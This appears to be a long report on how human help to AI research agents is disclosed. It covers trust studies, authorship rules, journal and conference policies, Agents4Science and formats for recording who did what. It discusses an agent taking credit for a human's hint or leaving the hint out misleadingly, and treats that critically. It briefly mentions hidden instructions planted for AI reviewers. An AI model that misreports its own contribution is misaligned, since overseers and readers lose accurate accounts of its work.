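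Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded differently and when participants already knew about the AI. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann explain the drop in terms of legitimacy, which is how far people see a way of working as proper and acceptable.

But the researchers say, in an account of the research for the University of Arizona, that later exposure reduces trust more than disclosure does. They also say it is unclear whether the penalty for disclosure will fade as AI becomes more common.

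A smaller experiment suggests that the effect on trust depends on how detailed the disclosure is. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) had 40 participants read news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Scores on a trust questionnaire and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed version, although about two-thirds of participants said they preferred it. Readers checked sources more often after either kind of disclosure. The study is too small to show that one-line disclosures are harmless, but it gives some reason to doubt that every disclosure lowers trust.

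These findings don't transfer directly to human help for an agent. A professor who admits to using AI contradicts the expectation that a person did the work. A company's admission that people helped its agent could lower trust for a similar reason, since readers expected a machine to have done the work, often because the company led them to. But it could also raise trust, because some readers will find an expert's involvement reassuring.

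Some loss of trust would also be appropriate. In the calculation above, learning about the hint lowered the reader's confidence that the agent is strong from 91% to the correct figure, 60%. A loss is regrettable only if it extends to something the help didn't affect, for instance if readers began to doubt a proof that a computer had already checked.

The finding on compulsory disclosure is more worrying for supporters of a rule. If honest operators lose trust even when everyone has to disclose, they will still be tempted to say as little as possible. Exposure would harm them more than disclosure, but this offsets the temptation only if exposure is likely, which requires someone to keep records and someone else to check them.

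### Agent, operator or publisher

The operator should make the main disclosure, because it knows most about the human work and can name someone to take responsibility for the disclosure's accuracy. But an operator who wants to promote the agent also has the strongest motive to leave things out.

The publisher can counter that motive by asking, before it presents the result, how many runs there were, whether anyone suggested an idea, and where the transcript is. A journal that never asks has a weak excuse for not knowing. The publisher is also responsible for its own headlines, since an accurate statement at the end of a paper won't help readers who see only an announcement that AI solved the problem alone. If the operator is also the publisher, no outsider asks these questions beforehand, so releasing the transcript matters more.

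An agent's duty is narrower. It should report the help it has a record of, and it shouldn't claim to know what happened outside its run or present someone else's idea as its own. If only people can be accountable, this is a standard of behavior rather than a duty, and the people who train and instruct the agent are responsible for whether it meets that standard. The standard is still worth having, because operators will often copy the agent's summary into the published account.

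### When an operator asks for silence

Suppose the mathematician tells the agent not to mention that the substitution was hers. The agent could leave that out of a proof, because a proof only has to show why the lemma is true. If a reader asks where the substitution came from, the agent could decline to discuss how the work was done. But it should not answer "I found it", or write that it worked without human help.

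An omission can mislead as badly as a false statement. Suppose an agent needed a person's hint to prove a lemma. Writing "I proved the lemma" is deceptive if the agent knows that readers will take it to mean "without essential help" and chooses the sentence for that reason. If it has to keep the hint confidential, it can write "Here is a proof of the lemma" without stating who found the proof. If a reader asks whether it had help and it declines to answer, the reader might suspect that it did. The operator can reduce that risk by having the agent decline all such questions, whether or not it had help, but should not have it lie.

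Developers' published rules broadly support this distinction. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave, lists honesty about what one did and didn't do as a standard of good professional work. The version published in January 2026 rules out lies and false impressions created through technically true statements or selective framing. Operators may ask Claude to withhold information within those limits. Claude can openly decline to answer, but should generally avoid being deliberately vague. Under these rules, Claude could keep the mathematician's hint confidential but could not take credit for it.

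OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists honesty and transparency among five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". The word "does" plausibly covers an agent's account of its own work. Newsroom America also describes an order of authority in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints. An operator's request for confidentiality therefore carries weight but can't override OpenAI's boundaries.

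An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) dealt with omission more directly, defining lying to include deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding of the truth. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He welcomed a new section instructing the model to support human oversight and make its actions legible. That would be difficult for an agent that concealed who had made the decisions.

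These documents describe intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In OpenAI's own tests, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance.

Microsoft's rules are still in draft. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation in September on a code of conduct for the company's own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide development from 2027. The code's main aim is to keep people in meaningful control of very capable AI. That is another reason to report human help accurately, because managers who think an agent worked alone may remove the people who were correcting its mistakes.

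### Disclosing what would change a reader's conclusion

A workable duty must separate the substitution from the hundreds of acts that nobody needs to hear about. Company reports raise a similar problem in US securities law. Since a 1976 Supreme Court decision, an omitted fact has counted as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information.

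The same idea can be adapted to agents. An account of an agent's work should disclose a human act if learning about it would change a conclusion that a reasonable reader would otherwise draw. Whether an act meets this test depends on what the account claims. A reader would draw few conclusions about the agent from a paper that says only that the lemma is true, but many from a company announcement that its agent "does research".

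Small acts can matter when added together. One restart may be trivial, but two hundred would show that the agent can't run unattended. Sometimes nobody knows how much an act mattered, because the agent might have found the substitution by itself an hour later. The operator should still disclose the act, since the reader is even less able to judge how much it mattered.

Applied to the mathematician's five acts, the rule gives different answers for different accounts:

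| Human act | Conclusion it could change | When to disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the lemma | The agent can find worthwhile problems | If the account credits the agent with research in general, and not just with this proof |
| Suggesting the substitution | The agent found the key idea | In any account that credits the agent with the proof |
| Restarting the crashed computation | The agent can finish such a run unattended | In a product announcement or a report on autonomy, but not in an ordinary mathematics paper |
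| Keeping the best of three proofs | The agent succeeds reliably | In any account that offers the proof as evidence of ability, with the number of runs and how she chose |
| Rewriting the introduction | The agent can explain why the result matters | If the account credits the agent with the whole paper |

The substitution would rank lower if it were a standard textbook trick, because learning about it would barely change a reader's view of the agent. The three runs would matter more if the other two proofs were wrong than if they were correct but clumsy, so she should say which they were.

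If she announces only the proof, she could meet the duty by writing, "An agent proved this lemma after I suggested the substitution. I ran it three times and chose the clearest proof. The other two were also correct."

The main weakness of a materiality rule is that the operator applies it first and may sincerely believe that a hint was minor. Securities law has the same problem and deals with it partly by letting regulators and courts examine a company's records afterwards. A materiality rule for agents would also need a transcript that someone other than the operator can inspect.

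## What authorship rules and submission policies require

Scientific journals had rules about hidden contributors long before agents existed, partly because drug companies used to pay professional writers to draft articles that well-known doctors then signed. These rules are fairly useful for identifying people left off a paper, but much less useful when the paper names someone and omits something she did, which is the usual situation when an operator publishes an agent's work.

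### Who counts as an author

Medical journals mostly follow the definition of authorship from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must have done all of the following:

- contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data
- drafted the paper or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content
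- approved the final version
- agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, including the investigation of any questions about its accuracy or integrity

A paper should list as authors all the people who meet these criteria and no one else. *Ghost authorship* means leaving out someone who meets them, though the term often also covers paid writers whose help the paper doesn't mention. *Gift authorship* means listing someone who doesn't meet them, typically a head of department whose name goes on every paper from the laboratory.

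People who meet only some of the criteria belong in the acknowledgements, and the paper should specify what they did. ICMJE also says authors can't disqualify a colleague by never showing them the draft, because anyone who meets the first criterion should have the chance to review and approve the paper.

The mathematician in the invented example would probably qualify as an author, because she suggested the substitution, rewrote the introduction, approved the paper and answers for it. Once she is on the byline, the criteria don't cover how the paper describes her work, even if it credits the agent with her substitution. ICMJE admits that a byline doesn't show what each author did, and it strongly encourages journals to publish contributions separately.

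If a colleague instead suggested the substitution in a message and the mathematician pasted it into the run, the paper leaves out a contributor. The colleague should be invited to work on the paper or, failing that, be acknowledged with a description of the suggestion. Omitting a hint would therefore violate ICMJE's criteria if it came from an outsider, but not if it came from an author. The criteria would also apply to experts who advise a company on its agent's proofs, but only if the company submits the proofs to a journal that follows ICMJE rather than, for example, posting them on its own website.

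A paper can also give an agent the equivalent of gift authorship by crediting it with a person's idea. ICMJE doesn't allow AI tools to be listed as authors, but its four authorship criteria don't cover a sentence in the abstract such as "the agent found the key substitution", which has much the same effect on readers.

### The fourteen CRediT roles

Many journals now publish who contributed what using the Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT), which the US standards organisation NISO maintains. NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* defines 14 roles. Four cover ideas and analysis (conceptualization, methodology, formal analysis and investigation), four cover technical work (software, data curation, validation and visualization), and four cover support and management (resources, funding acquisition, supervision and project administration). The other two are writing the original draft, and reviewing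 and editing it.

CRediT doesn't determine who is an author. NISO recommends also giving roles to people in the acknowledgements, so a paper could list a role for a colleague who supplied a hint. Several people can share a role, and a journal can mark each person's part as "lead", "equal" or "supporting".

Some of the mathematician's acts fit these roles well. Choosing the lemma is conceptualization, which NISO defines as forming the overall goals of the research. Rewriting the introduction is reviewing and editing. The substitution could come under methodology or formal analysis. Restarting the crashed computation might count as investigation, but no role clearly covers choosing the best of three proofs.

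The larger problem is that one label covers very different amounts of work. "Formal analysis" beside the mathematician's name could mean that she wrote the whole proof or suggested one line of it. CRediT assigns roles to people, so the agent's algebra may also end up under her name. The contribution statement would then give the agent too little credit, even though the abstract gives it too much. *ACORN* (2026), a reporting checklist for research that used AI agents, partly addresses this by applying the CRediT roles to the agent as well.

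Marking the agent as "lead" and the mathematician as "supporting" would be more accurate. But "supporting" could describe a decisive idea or a corrected typo, so readers would still need a sentence about what she suggested.

### How people judge their share of joint work

Contribution statements usually depend on people's memory of their own work, and people tend to overestimate how much they did. In a 1979 experiment, Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 married couples to judge who was responsible for 20 household activities, such as making breakfast, shopping and taking important decisions, with each spouse answering separately. The two spouses' claims added up to more than 100%, so at least one of them must have claimed too much.

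Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) studied the same tendency among academics in *The Costs and Benefits of Undoing Egocentric Responsibility Assessments in Groups*. They selected 145 articles with three to six authors each from five journals on organisational behaviour and contacted all 484 authors, of whom 197 replied. They randomly split the articles into two groups. In one group, authors reported only their own percentage of the work. In the other, authors first wrote down their co-authors' initials and thought about what each had contributed, then gave a percentage for everyone.

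Such a team can overclaim without anyone being wildly wrong. If four co-authors each claim 35%, which may seem reasonable to all of them, the total is 140%. Caruso and colleagues found that people claimed less when they considered each of the others in turn. But those who had contributed a lot then became less satisfied with the group, and less interested in working with it again, than those who had contributed little. Nearly half of the first and second authors replied but only 10% of the fourth authors did, so the study has few complete teams whose claims can be added up.

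People overestimate their part in shared work partly out of vanity, but also because they recall their own contributions more easily, having always been present for them and often absent for everyone else's. They also tend to think of the others as one group, which hides what each member did. Memory seems to matter even when there is no credit to gain, since people also overestimate their part in bad outcomes.

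If the same thing happens with agents, the mathematician will remember typing the substitution much better than the 39 steps she may not have watched, so she would overestimate her own share. The publicity that comes with AI results gives her a reason to understate it in public, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. The experiments involved only people, and people may judge a machine's share differently from another person's. The experiments are still a good reason to distrust percentages from memory, and to have people list specific acts before they estimate anyone's share.

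### What journals and conferences require

Most submission policies require the human authors to do the reporting, and what they must report is mainly their use of AI. ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. According to its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. They should do so in both the cover letter and the paper, describing writing help in the acknowledgements and data analysis in the methods section. Under *Use of AI by Authors*, authors who don't disclose their use of AI may face corrective action, and in some cases the omission may count as misconduct.

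*Nature* also requires a statement of what each author contributed, so its policy comes closest, among the journal policies here, to covering the work humans did. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, counts AI among the significant tools that authors should report. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences, revise their rules from year to year, so the table gives the year when a requirement comes from a particular edition.

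| Body | What authors must report | Penalty for leaving it out | Would it catch an author's own hint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Which AI tools they used, how and why | Corrective action, possibly a finding of misconduct | No |
| *Nature* | Use of language models beyond copy-editing, and each author's contribution | No specific penalty | Only if the contribution statement is detailed |
| arXiv | Significant use of AI tools, by the standards of the field | No specific penalty | No |
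| NeurIPS (2025) | AI use that is an important, original or non-standard part of the method | Rejection if the required checklist is missing | No |
| ICML | Mainly a rule of responsibility: authors answer for all content, including AI text | General rules on misconduct | No |
| ICLR (2026) | Use of language models | Rejection without review for extensive undisclosed use | No |
| Leiden Declaration | Automated tools and computing resources, and the sources of ideas | None | No, but it covers ideas from earlier papers |

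When a machine-learning paper is about the agent itself, ordinary standards for describing an experiment are more useful than any of these AI policies. Hints and retries are part of the experimental conditions, and a reviewer can reasonably object if the paper leaves them out. A mathematics paper that only used an agent has no experiment to describe, so no similar standard would prompt its authors to mention a hint.

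The AI policies are also vague about what a disclosure should contain. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) examined 65 leading computer science conferences and found AI disclosure policies at 35. Of these, 29 borrowed closely from the policies of four professional societies, none of which specified which details a disclosure must include.

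They also surveyed 109 computer scientists, who rated how necessary it was to disclose AI use in 21 research tasks. On a scale from 1 (never necessary) to 5 (always necessary), the average rating was 2.95. Respondents thought disclosure was more necessary when the AI had supplied most of the contribution and initiative than when the author had. To judge a disclosure, a reader who shares this view needs to know how much the person did, but a policy that covers only AI use doesn't require authors to report this.

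Disclosure statements often leave out what researchers most want to see. Mohapatra and Pruthi analysed 13,867 of them and found disclosures in 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Survey participants consistently expected authors to state that they took responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but 77% of the ICLR statements and 98% of the EMNLP statements did not include this. Authors most often disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code, which participants thought less important to disclose.

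### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have addressed hidden human work more directly. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) came out on 2 June after a conference of about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists and other scholars at Leiden University. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It recommends that every paper include a separate section on the tools and computing resources used, and it reserves credit and responsibility for people, because AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result".

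The working group was particularly worried about results that appear in press releases or blog posts without a research paper. It warned that these often exaggerate the importance of automated tools and undervalue the earlier human work that made the tools possible. The declaration therefore says authors should look for the sources of a new result, and say so explicitly when they can't attribute an idea satisfactorily.

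This would have made a difference for Richard Schwartz, whose method three AI systems adapted in First Proof's second round. An author who submitted one of those proofs would have had to search for Schwartz's paper or admit that the origin of the method was unclear. The declaration is less useful for the hint at step 12, because its section on tools has no place for the hint and its advice on attribution is mainly about prior work. An author who took the declaration's warning about human labour seriously would probably mention the hint anyway.

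The declaration calls on mathematicians who collaborate with companies to meet the same standards, but it has no penalties and can't bind a company's press office. Leiden University (2026) reports that *Nature* endorsed it in an editorial. Some critics thought it didn't go far enough, while others said mathematicians should embrace AI for the opportunities it creates.

### A proposed standard for all fields

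An international group of research-integrity specialists is trying to replace the current mixture of policies with one standard. Its work formed a track of the 2026 World Conference on Research Integrity. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) set out proposals for the second of three rounds of consultation, which ran from July to October. The proposals are not yet rules, and they cover only the use of AI in peer-reviewed articles.

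Under the proposed threshold, authors should disclose AI use if it "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or how they report it. To decide, they would consider whether another specialist would reasonably need the information to understand how they did the research or to assess its reliability. Spellchecking would normally fall below the threshold, but several minor uses could together exceed it.

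Authors would classify what they disclose under 18 research tasks, from generating ideas and developing hypotheses to analysing data and editing the manuscript. Weaver and colleagues also asked whether journals should require a statement even from authors with nothing to report. Currently, a missing statement may mean that the authors used no AI, thought their use too minor to mention, decided to hide it, or never considered disclosure.

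Most of this would work equally well in reverse. People who publish an agent's result could disclose any human act that substantively shaped or replaced the agent's judgement. They would have to disclose the substitution but not a single restart, though two hundred restarts might count. A required statement could read, "No person supplied a mathematical idea during the run." An operator who had given a hint would find it harder to sign that statement than to say nothing, and a transcript could prove it false.

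The task list would need some changes. It has no category for choosing among finished outputs, and it leaves out project management because AI use there is unlikely to affect what an article reports. But a person managing an agent can easily affect the result by deciding when to stop it, restart it or give it a different problem.

The consultation does cover one kind of human work, by asking what authors should say about how they checked the AI's output. One of its sample statements says that a named author re-ran the analyses and compared them with the raw data. Such a statement would show readers who checked a proof, but not who suggested how to prove it. Slides that the International Science Council (2026) published from the conference raise the broader question of what role people play when an "AI scientist" does the research. The proposals address that question mainly in terms of responsibility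 and checking.

### Agents4Science

The Agents4Science conference, which researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI held online on 22 October 2025, required authors to estimate how much of their research AI did. Every paper had to have an AI as its first author. The organisers argued in *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) that existing norms encourage researchers to "hide or minimize AI's contributions", and they wanted to see what would happen if researchers had no reason to do so.

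Agents4Science allowed people to offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback, but required the agent to do the core work, including the coding, figures and writing. It also asked human co-authors to "clearly document their contributions in the submission", which would include any hints they gave the agent.

The main tool was a form that divided research into four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. For each stage, authors chose a grade and explained it in a few sentences. Grade A meant that people did at least 95% of the work, B that they did 50–95%, C that AI did 50–95%, and D that AI did at least 95%. The form also had a question about the AI's limitations.

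In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report that the conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models reviewed the other 253. The 79 papers with the best scores also went to a human expert, and the organisers accepted 48.

Authors reported a D at all four stages in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues took this as a sign that better work tended to involve people more. The evidence is weak, because 14.9% of the accepted papers is about seven and 23.3% would have been about eleven, a difference that could be chance. On a broader measure the two rates are almost equal, since AI did most of the work at every stage in 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers.

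The differences between stages are clearer. David Powers, a computer scientist at Flinders University who attended the conference, reported in Science Media Centre's *First conference for entirely AI-authored research papers* (2025) that less than a third of submissions had a D for the hypothesis, compared with almost half for data analysis and over half for writing. People were therefore most involved at the start, when a small contribution can determine the rest of the work.

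All of these figures come from the authors' own estimates. The organisers ran automated checks for invented references and for hidden instructions to the AI reviewers, but they do not describe any check of the grades.

At least one completed form contradicts itself. *Mutual Wanting in Human--AI Interaction* (2025), a paper on how people react to new versions of chatbots, has a B (mostly human) for the hypothesis, experiments and writing, and an A (almost entirely human) for data analysis. But according to the explanations on the form, AI developed the research topic, wrote all the code, produced all the text and did the analysis "without human contribution". Whoever filled in the form probably read the scale backwards.

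Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* combines the four grades into an autonomy score out of 12. The maximum would be 12 if A counts as 0 and D as 3. On that scale, the paper's grades add up to only 3, although its explanations suggest a score close to 12. Anyone who looked only at the scores would class the paper as mostly human research.

Readers also learn more about what people did from the explanations than from the letters. In the same paper, people gave the AI its initial data, approved or rejected its ideas, and switched to a different agent or restarted from an earlier point when the work stalled. *LECTOR* (2025), a paper on scheduling revision for language learners, has a C for its hypothesis and a D for its experiments. According to its explanations, people supplied the research direction and some existing papers, then checked that the AI's experiments stayed on course.

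A deeper problem with the percentages is that the integrity group, which decided against a numerical threshold, found no clear way to calculate what proportion of a result came from AI. The agent in the invented example carried out nearly all of the 40 steps, so its operator could honestly give it a D for the proof. But the substitution may have been the only difficult idea in the proof, and readers could learn that only from the written explanation, not from the grade.

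### Copyright and patents

US copyright and patent law require people to identify the human part of a work, because neither protects work a machine created alone. Copyright protects only what a human author created. Jonathan Harlen, a law lecturer at Southern Cross University, told the Science Media Centre that neither US nor Australian law recognises a human author of AI-generated work, even if a person wrote long, highly specialised prompts for it.

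Since March 2023, the US Copyright Office has required applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and to explain briefly what the human author contributed. Earlier that year, it reconsidered its registration of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova with images from the AI system Midjourney. It kept the registration for Kashtanova's text and for the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but excluded the individual images. The Office can cancel a registration if the applicant left out the required information, and a court can disregard one if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Office to refuse it.

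The mathematician could register the copyright in the introduction she rewrote, but would have to exclude the agent's text of the proof. She wouldn't have to mention the substitution, because copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. Her choice of one finished proof out of three would probably not count as authorship either. An application could therefore be complete and accurate without mentioning the substitution or the choice, the two facts that matter most to someone judging the agent.

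Patent law comes closer to requiring disclosure of what humans contributed, because it deals with ideas. Nobody can patent a lemma, but a chemist who uses an agent to design a drug might personally suggest the change to the molecule that makes it work. Under guidance that the US Patent and Trademark Office issued in November 2025, only people can be inventors, and an AI system counts as a tool, like laboratory equipment. The application must name whoever conceived the invention, and courts define conception as forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Each inventor normally signs a declaration, and a wilful false statement in it is a crime.

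A joint inventor must contribute something significant relative to the whole invention, and must do more than explain what specialists already knew. If an outside chemist supplied the decisive change and the application leaves them out, a court can invalidate the patent unless the owner corrects the list of inventors. If the chemist only pointed to a standard textbook method, they aren't an inventor, and leaving them out doesn't affect the patent. An applicant would therefore have to name an outsider who gave an important hint, but wouldn't have to state which of the listed inventors had which idea. That usually comes out only in a lawsuit, when the other side can demand the laboratory's records and the transcript.

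Patent applicants also have a reason to exaggerate what people did, because an invention conceived entirely by an agent has no human inventor and can't be patented. Companies that advertise their agents have the opposite incentive. A company that announces its agent designed a drug without human help will have trouble naming an inventor for the same drug.

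## Ways of writing down who did what

A patent application has to name whoever had the inventive idea, but people who publish an agent's other work can choose how to describe it. Some formats give the whole collaboration a single grade, while others list it exchange by exchange or line by line. Most designers of these formats mainly wanted to describe the AI's part, so the formats vary widely in how much of the human part they preserve.

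### Grades

Feng and colleagues proposed grading AI-assisted mathematics on two separate scales, partly modelled on the numbered levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The first gives an *autonomy level*, a coarse grade for how much of a result came from the AI without essential human input:

- H (primarily human): people produced the core mathematics, and AI helped with minor matters such as literature searches or routine proofs.
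- C (collaboration): people and AI both contributed something essential.
- A (essentially autonomous): AI generated the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

The second scale grades the mathematics, regardless of who produced it. Level 0 means negligible novelty, as in a student exercise, and level 1 means a new result too slight for a research paper. Level 2 covers nearly all publishable research. Level 3 is for major advances of the kind published in the top five journals, and level 4 is for landmarks such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

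The team graded its own results as follows:

| Result | Grade | How people and AI divided the work |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 | A0 | AI solved them in whole or in part, and people corrected minor inaccuracies |
| Erdős problem 1051 | A1 | The same |
| Eigenweights | A2 | People posed the questions and wrote the paper |
| Independence polynomials | C2 | AI outlined the main proof, and people worked it out |
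| Generalisation of Erdős problem 1051 | C2 | People and AI took turns extending the result |
| Arithmetic volumes | H2 | AI supplied a proof that the authors preferred to their own |
| Bounds for decision processes | H2 | AI improved one crucial ingredient |

Two scales are useful because "solved autonomously" sounds much less impressive next to a 0 for significance. The autonomy grades are harder to apply. For the last paper in the table, Carlo Pagano had proved a bound that a group of computer scientists needed. Aletheia later found a better one, which the paper used. The team still graded the paper H, because the AI's contribution was a small portion of it and the authors could have supplied that portion themselves. The authors did already have a bound that was good enough for their purpose, but no person or other AI had matched Aletheia's.

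The team also considered a mathematician who gets a key idea from talking to an AI that makes no mathematical contribution. The team would grade the result H, even if the research might never have happened without the AI. It gave no matching rule for a person who inspires an agent. Suppose the mathematician in the invented example had said at step 12 only that an expression looked awkward, and the agent had then found the substitution. The same reasoning in reverse would give the proof an A. A reader who wanted to know whether the agent could have found the proof alone would not learn about the remark that prompted the substitution.

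In the example, she suggested the substitution herself. Assuming the lemma is new but minor, it would be graded C1 if the substitution was essential and A1 if it was a routine trick. She would have to judge which it was, and readers would see only the letter. Neither grade would record the restart or the two discarded runs.

*Credit Where Credit Is Due* (Caparelli Piochi, ICML 2026) proposes a different scheme, a single scale with four levels and a form of credit for each. An AI that carries out specified calculations is a tool, and a research paper should cite it or mention it in the methods section. An assistant suggests options for a person to choose from, and belongs in the acknowledgements. A collaborator generates hypotheses and designs experiments that people then validate, and the paper should include a structured statement of what it contributed. An autonomous discoverer does the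 research from start to finish. The paper should describe its part in a separate section, and named people must take responsibility for specific aspects of the work.

The scheme is meant to stop researchers from hiding AI contributions to claim full credit, so it mostly guards against understating the AI's role. The agent that proved the lemma would probably count as a collaborator. Its contribution statement would have to identify the system, its role, its known limitations and how people validated the result, but nothing on that list would prompt the mathematician to mention her substitution. The scheme also treats autonomy and intellectual contribution as rising together. The lemma example doesn't fit that pattern, because the agent carried out nearly all the steps by itself but may have got the main idea from someone else.

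### Interaction cards

Feng and colleagues also designed a "Human-AI Interaction Card", which lists the main exchanges in order and links to the raw prompts and outputs. They published one for each of three papers.

The eigenweights card has six lines. In the first, a person asks Aletheia to compute the eigenweights for a family of groups called Type A. In the second, Aletheia gives a fully correct solution, and the card lists the four techniques it used. The person then asks the same question about Type C, and Aletheia solves it with a variant of the same techniques. The last two lines repeat this for Type D. According to the card, people contributed only the questions, which fits the grade of A.

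The card starts at the first question and leaves out how the team came to ask it. The project grew out of an internal test in which models tried to compute one set of eigenweights that the researchers already knew. No model could do it at first, but a later one succeeded, which encouraged the team to try the general problem and gave them some reason to expect success.

The card for the paper on independence polynomials has five lines. The paper is about independent sets, which are sets of points in a network, no two of which are directly connected.

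1. A person asks for a proof of an inequality about these sets.
2. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, gives a fully correct solution.
3. The person asks for a harder extension of the result.
4. Aletheia returns an outline with the crucial ideas, including several key lemmas and ways to reduce the problem to simpler ones.
5. People work out the details and devise new, simpler proofs.

Here the AI supplied the strategy and people did much of the detailed work, while the reverse was true of the lemma. Both would get a C, so only the card records this difference.

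But the card leaves out some of the selecting the researchers did. According to a footnote, they gave the same prompt to other models and found only Aletheia's output useful. The main text also attributes the first solution to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, not Gemini 3. The discrepancy is small, but anyone repeating the work would need to know which model to use. The third card reduces another collaboration to five lines, although the paper describes that interaction as "too messy to replicate exactly".

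A card for the lemma could look like this:

| Who | What they did |
|---|---|
| Human | Asked for a proof of the lemma |
| Agent | Began a proof (steps 1–11) |
| Human | Suggested a substitution (step 12) |
| Agent | Continued the proof with the substitution until a computation crashed (step 25) |
| Human | Restarted the computation |
| Agent | Completed the proof (step 40) |
| Human | Chose this proof from three runs and rewrote the introduction |

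This account is fairly good, and most readers could take it in within a minute. Its main weakness is that it gives the restart as much space as the substitution, so readers have to work out for themselves which mattered. None of DeepMind's three cards has a line for choosing among outputs, so the last line is an addition.

For results graded C or A, Feng and colleagues suggest publishing at least the prompts and outputs that contain the AI's essential insights. To disclose human help, authors would also have to publish the prompts that contain a person's essential insights, such as the message at step 12.

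### Dialog reports

Another format singles out the exchanges that changed the course of the work. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes a "dialog report" that an AI agent compiles from the record of a finished collaboration. A person first decides who the report is for, what should stay private and how bluntly to describe the AI's mistakes. The agent then numbers the substantive messages and quotes the person's words exactly, so others can check the report against the record.

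The central count is the *correction ledger*, which covers messages that changed the next technical step, the scope of the work or the conditions for accepting a result. The agent counts the human's corrections of the AI separately from the AI's corrections of the human, and leaves out changes of language or format. The report must state the counting rule and give both possible totals when an item is borderline. At the end, the person confirms how the agent classified the borderline items.

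The report also identifies *inflection points*, the messages without which the next answer would have been different. For each one, it quotes the decisive words and describes what the human and the AI each contributed and what the AI could have done better.

For the lemma, the ledger would show one correction from human to AI and none from AI to human. The restart probably wouldn't count because it changed no technical move. The only inflection point would be step 12, recorded with the mathematician's exact words. The report would include a note beside them that she suggested the substitution and the agent carried it out. The note might also include the judgment that the agent should have tried some standard substitutions before she stepped in.

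This distinguishes the substitution from the restart, which the card couldn't do. But the report covers only what is in the record. If the mathematician compared the three proofs on paper and rewrote the introduction in a text editor, neither would appear, and an idea she got from a colleague would appear as hers.

Eigner and colleagues give no overall figure for AI's share of the work because they see no common measure for a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of code and an author's final approval. They add that their counts describe the record and do not measure authorship.

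They did not run the dialog report on their own worked example, which tested only their tools for checking mathematics. One of the two claims in the example was that the largest value of *x*e^(−*x*), for *x* ≥ 0, is 0.37. The maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is correct if 0.37 is rounded and false if it is exact. They say the report would have credited the AI with proposing the claim and the human with deciding which reading was meant. Most other formats would miss a decision like that. But without a trial, nobody knows whether two people applying the method to the same record would get the same counts.

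### Stage-by-stage descriptions

Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, reviewed recent AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. They describe each result stage by stage, with a separate scale for each. (Their A stands for analytical verification and has nothing to do with DeepMind's A.)

| Stage | Scale | The lemma |
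|---|---|---|
| Formulation | F-0: a person poses the problem; F-1: AI refines it; F-2: AI originates it | F-0 |
| Solution | S-0: direct prompting; S-1: sustained exchange with a person; S-2: automated search or an agent in a harness | S-2 |
| Verification of the reasoning | A-0: not fully checked; A-1: checked by the authors; A-2: by an independent expert; A-3: by a proof assistant such as Lean | A-1, if the mathematician checked every step |
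| Verification of computations | N-0: none needed; N-1: ordinary numerical evidence; N-2: a rigorous certificate; N-3: a certificate that others have repeated or formally verified | N-0, if the proof doesn't rely on the computation that crashed |
| Articulation | T-0: AI writes the account; T-1: authors revise an AI draft; T-2: people lead the writing | T-1 |

This format is much better than the others at showing who posed the problem, who checked the proof and who wrote it up. But the code for the solution stage describes a way of working, so S-2 would apply to the lemma with or without the hint. Someone who thought the substitution was the main contribution could add S-1, though that would suggest a longer conversation than took place.

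Tian and Narayanan partly deal with this by asking authors to describe the important components in words. They say a short lemma may deserve prominent disclosure if it removed the main obstacle to a theorem, and would presumably say the same about a one-line substitution. One of their examples, a paper by Mahdavifar and Beirami, needed two descriptions. AI systems proved its first theorem under the authors' high-level direction, but the authors themselves directed the investigation behind the second part, choosing the constructions and interpreting the evidence.

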